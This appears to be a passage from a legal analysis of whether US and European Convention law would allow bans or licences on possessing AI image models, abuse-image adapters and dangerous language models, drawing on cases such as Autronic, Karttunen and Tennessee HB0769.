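The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and the home in Article 8 and freedom of expression in Article 10. A state may restrict either right by law for purposes such as preventing crime or protecting other people, if the restriction is proportionate. To decide whether it is proportionate, British judges usually ask whether the aim is important enough to justify the restriction, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance overall. If an Act of Parliament fails this test, judges must interpret it to fit the Convention if possible. Otherwise they may declare it incompatible, but they can't strike it down, and Parliament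 decides what to do.

European judges can largely avoid deciding whether weights are speech. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a case about a satellite dish, the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 protects the means of sending and receiving information as well as its content. An image model could plausibly count as such a means. A ban on possessing one would then fall within Article 10, but the state can still justify it.

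A ban on abuse images of real children is easy to justify. In *Karttunen v. Finland* (2011), an artist had downloaded such images and exhibited them to criticise how easy they were to find. The Finnish courts convicted her despite her motive but imposed no punishment, which helped make the result proportionate, and the European Court rejected her complaint. The Convention can even require governments to act. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the court found that Finland had violated a boy's rights because its law gave the police no way to identify whoever had placed a sexual advertisement about him online.

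The proportionality test can still protect some possession. In 2012 Sweden's Supreme Court acquitted a translator of Japanese comics over 39 drawings on his computer that lower courts had treated as child pornography. It held that punishing him for possessing them would restrict freedom of expression more than was necessary. A British court is unlikely to follow that ruling, since Parliament deliberately banned some drawings. But the case shows that European countries disagree about pictures that involve no real child.

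A challenge to section 46A as a whole would very probably fail. Its aim is as important as any, and courts generally let Parliament choose between a possession offence and a less intrusive one that requires further intent. Prosecuting the criminologist who collects adapters to study prices would be harder to justify, because the section has no research defence and Article 10 gives academic work particular weight.

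### Narrow and broad offences compared

| What the offence covers | United States | Britain and other Convention countries |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters made to produce sexual images of a real child | Probably valid | Valid |
| Adapters made to produce obscene images of invented children | Probably valid, but untested | Valid for realistic images, less certain for drawings |
| Every image model that can produce such images | Almost certainly invalid | Very probably disproportionate |
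| Listed language models held without a licence | Uncertain | Probably valid if the evidence of danger is good |
| All possession of those language models | Probably invalid | Doubtful |

Tennessee's offence shows that even a narrow American ban can easily go too far. As filed, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Tennessee House Bill HB0769* (2025) covered software and other tools "designed for the purpose" of making material in which a minor takes part in real or simulated sexual activity. Simulated activity had to be patently offensive, but the bill did not otherwise require the material to be obscene or the minor to be real. A defendant could argue that this wording covers tools for making pictures that *Free Speech Coalition* protects. The Tennessee Courts list the offence as in force since July 2025, and nobody seems to have challenged it on this point.

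The bill handles proof of design better than section 46A does. It directs judges to consider the defendant's own statements, any instructions or advertising that came with the tool, and whether the tool has legitimate uses. These factors would help protect A and B. But the list also includes whether the defendant has illegal material, which shows what the defendant wanted but very little about why somebody else designed the tool.

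A ban on every capable image model would fail in both systems for much the same reason: nearly everyone it covered would be using the model lawfully. American courts can strike down a whole law if it punishes a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately punish. In the invented figures used earlier, a capability test covered 999 innocent people for each offender. Even if the weights are not speech, a judge would be hard to persuade that depriving a million people of a common way to make pictures does not burden speech.

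D's position is less clear because a language model mostly produces text, and American law protects a good deal of dangerous text. A 1999 federal law on bomb-making instructions applies only if the person teaching or distributing them intends them to be used for a serious crime, or knows that the recipient intends to use them for one. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act requires no such intention. Congress could say that it is regulating what D's model does, such as breaking into computers, rather than what it writes. That argument is fairly good for a model that carries out attacks itself, but weaker for one that explains laboratory methods to its user.

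A licence is usually easier to justify than a ban, but American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before people speak, known as prior restraints. Mark and Scher think that restricting the release of open models would be a prior restraint. Keeping a model at home is less like publishing, so a court might treat a licence to do so more like a permit for explosives. To have a good chance of surviving in court in either system, a licensing scheme would need published criteria, a short deadline for decisions and a quick appeal to a judge, so that officials could not stop a security researcher's work by leaving the application unanswered.
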